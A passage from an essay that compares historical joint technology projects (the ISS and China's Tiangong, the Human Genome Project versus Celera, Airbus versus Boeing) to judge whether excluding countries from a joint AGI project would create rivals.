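China never joined the International Space Station. Since 2011, an American law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. China launched its first small space laboratory five months after the law passed and finished a permanent station, Tiangong, in 2022. China's leaders had approved a programme that would end with a space station in 1992, almost 19 years before the amendment, so the law cannot explain the original plan, although commentators often present the station as a result of the exclusion. The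 law may have strengthened their commitment and ended any chance of a shared station.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read human DNA by 2005. The United States and Britain did most of the work, and laboratories in Japan, France, Germany and later China also contributed. The project was an addition to a field that anyone could enter.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the main British funder of the public Human Genome Project, greatly increased its support. That autumn the project's leaders moved the finishing date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

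The timing leaves little doubt that competition sped up the public project. Scientists on the project have said they feared Celera would patent the genome or restrict access to it. Better machines also made the new dates possible, and the corporate group that owned Celera sold them to both sides.

The speed also affected quality. The public project released a draft with many gaps and errors before finishing the careful version it had planned. In this case the loss was temporary, because scientists could correct the sequence later, and they published a much more complete one in 2003.

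The public Human Genome Project also helped its rival, Celera. The project's laboratories released new data within a day, and Celera used the data in its own genome assembly. Celera could not have released its results the same way without losing customers, so the openness mainly helped Celera.

### Airbus

France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build the first Airbus aircraft, and Spain and Britain later became partners. Governments lent money to develop new models, and the companies repaid it only if the aircraft sold well.

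Boeing and the American government objected that these loans were unfair subsidies. In 1992 the two sides agreed to limit them to a third of development costs. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2004 and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Union responded with its own case against American support for Boeing. The WTO found that both sides had broken the rules. It allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and the European Union to put them on about $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

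Airbus certainly increased competition with Boeing. Whether it caused American subsidies is less clear, since Boeing had benefited from military and NASA research long before Airbus existed. The number of large manufacturers did not keep growing, because Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997.

The rivalry later contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had developed the aircraft quickly after Airbus announced a more efficient version of its competing A320, and investigators for the US House transportation committee listed pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes. By then Airbus was an ordinary listed company with some state shareholders, so the crashes are evidence more about competition between two manufacturers than about joint projects.

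### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who was left out | Sole developer? | What rivals or partners did | Evidence that the project caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat and the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union, which rejected the terms | Intended as the only commercial system | Founded Intersputnik | Good for the organisation; poor for Soviet satellites |
| Intelsat and Europe | Nobody, but European members had little control | As above | Built Symphonie, won the right to regional systems, built Ariane | Good for Symphonie; partial for Ariane |
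| Manhattan Project | The Soviet Union; Britain after 1946 | For the Western allies | Built their own bombs | The American bomb sped up the Soviet one; exclusion mattered less |
| Baruch Plan | Nobody, if all had agreed | Yes, as proposed | The Soviet Union continued its programme | None; the programme came first |
| CERN | The United States and the Soviet Union | No | Communist countries founded Dubna | Partial |
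| International Space Station | China | No | China built Tiangong | Poor; the plan came before the American ban |
| Human Genome Project | Private companies | No | Celera entered, and the project then sped up | Good for the faster timetable |
| Airbus | American manufacturers | No | Boeing competed, and both sides fought over subsidies | Good for competition; poor for American subsidies |

In most of these cases, the excluded country was already working on the technology. Exclusion affected the timing, cost or political support of its programme more than the decision to have one. This weakens the claim that leaving a country out creates a competitor. But the Soviet Union, Britain and China all completed the programmes they had started, so a bloc has little reason to hope that exclusion will make its rival give up.

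Partners could also become rivals. France and West Germany challenged Intelsat while they were members, and Britain built its bomb with scientists who had worked on the American one. In both cases, the weaker partners had accepted the leader's terms for lack of an alternative, then tried to acquire one because the terms did not suit them.

These cases can't show how often any of this happens. They are well known partly because someone built an impressive rival. Fewer historians would study a joint project that everyone accepted, or one whose excluded neighbour quietly gave up. Eight cases from different fields are also too few to separate the effect of membership from the effects of money, military value or relations between the governments.

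Most of these projects also differ from AGI in what was at stake. Only the atomic cases concerned a technology with decisive military value, and there the excluded power did not give up or wait for better terms. None of the technologies could improve itself, so a country that was four years behind with its bomb or ten years behind with its rocket could still catch up, whereas a country that fell behind in AI might fear that it never would. That fear could make exclusion more provocative than it was in any of these cases, or it could make a follower give up sooner.

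Supporters of joint projects can reply that Intelsat and CERN should be judged by what their members wanted from them. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent within five years, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and grew from 11 members to more than 135. CERN gave European physicists the shared machines it was founded to build, and other countries copied its design when they set up joint laboratories in astronomy and molecular biology. Both projects succeeded even though they had rivals in Intersputnik and Dubna.

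This defence of the two organisations is fair, but both could succeed alongside rivals, because a second satellite network or physics laboratory did their members no harm beyond some lost customers or prestige. The success of an AI project that aimed to make development safer would depend much more on what its rivals did, since a disaster at a rival laboratory could also harm the project's members.
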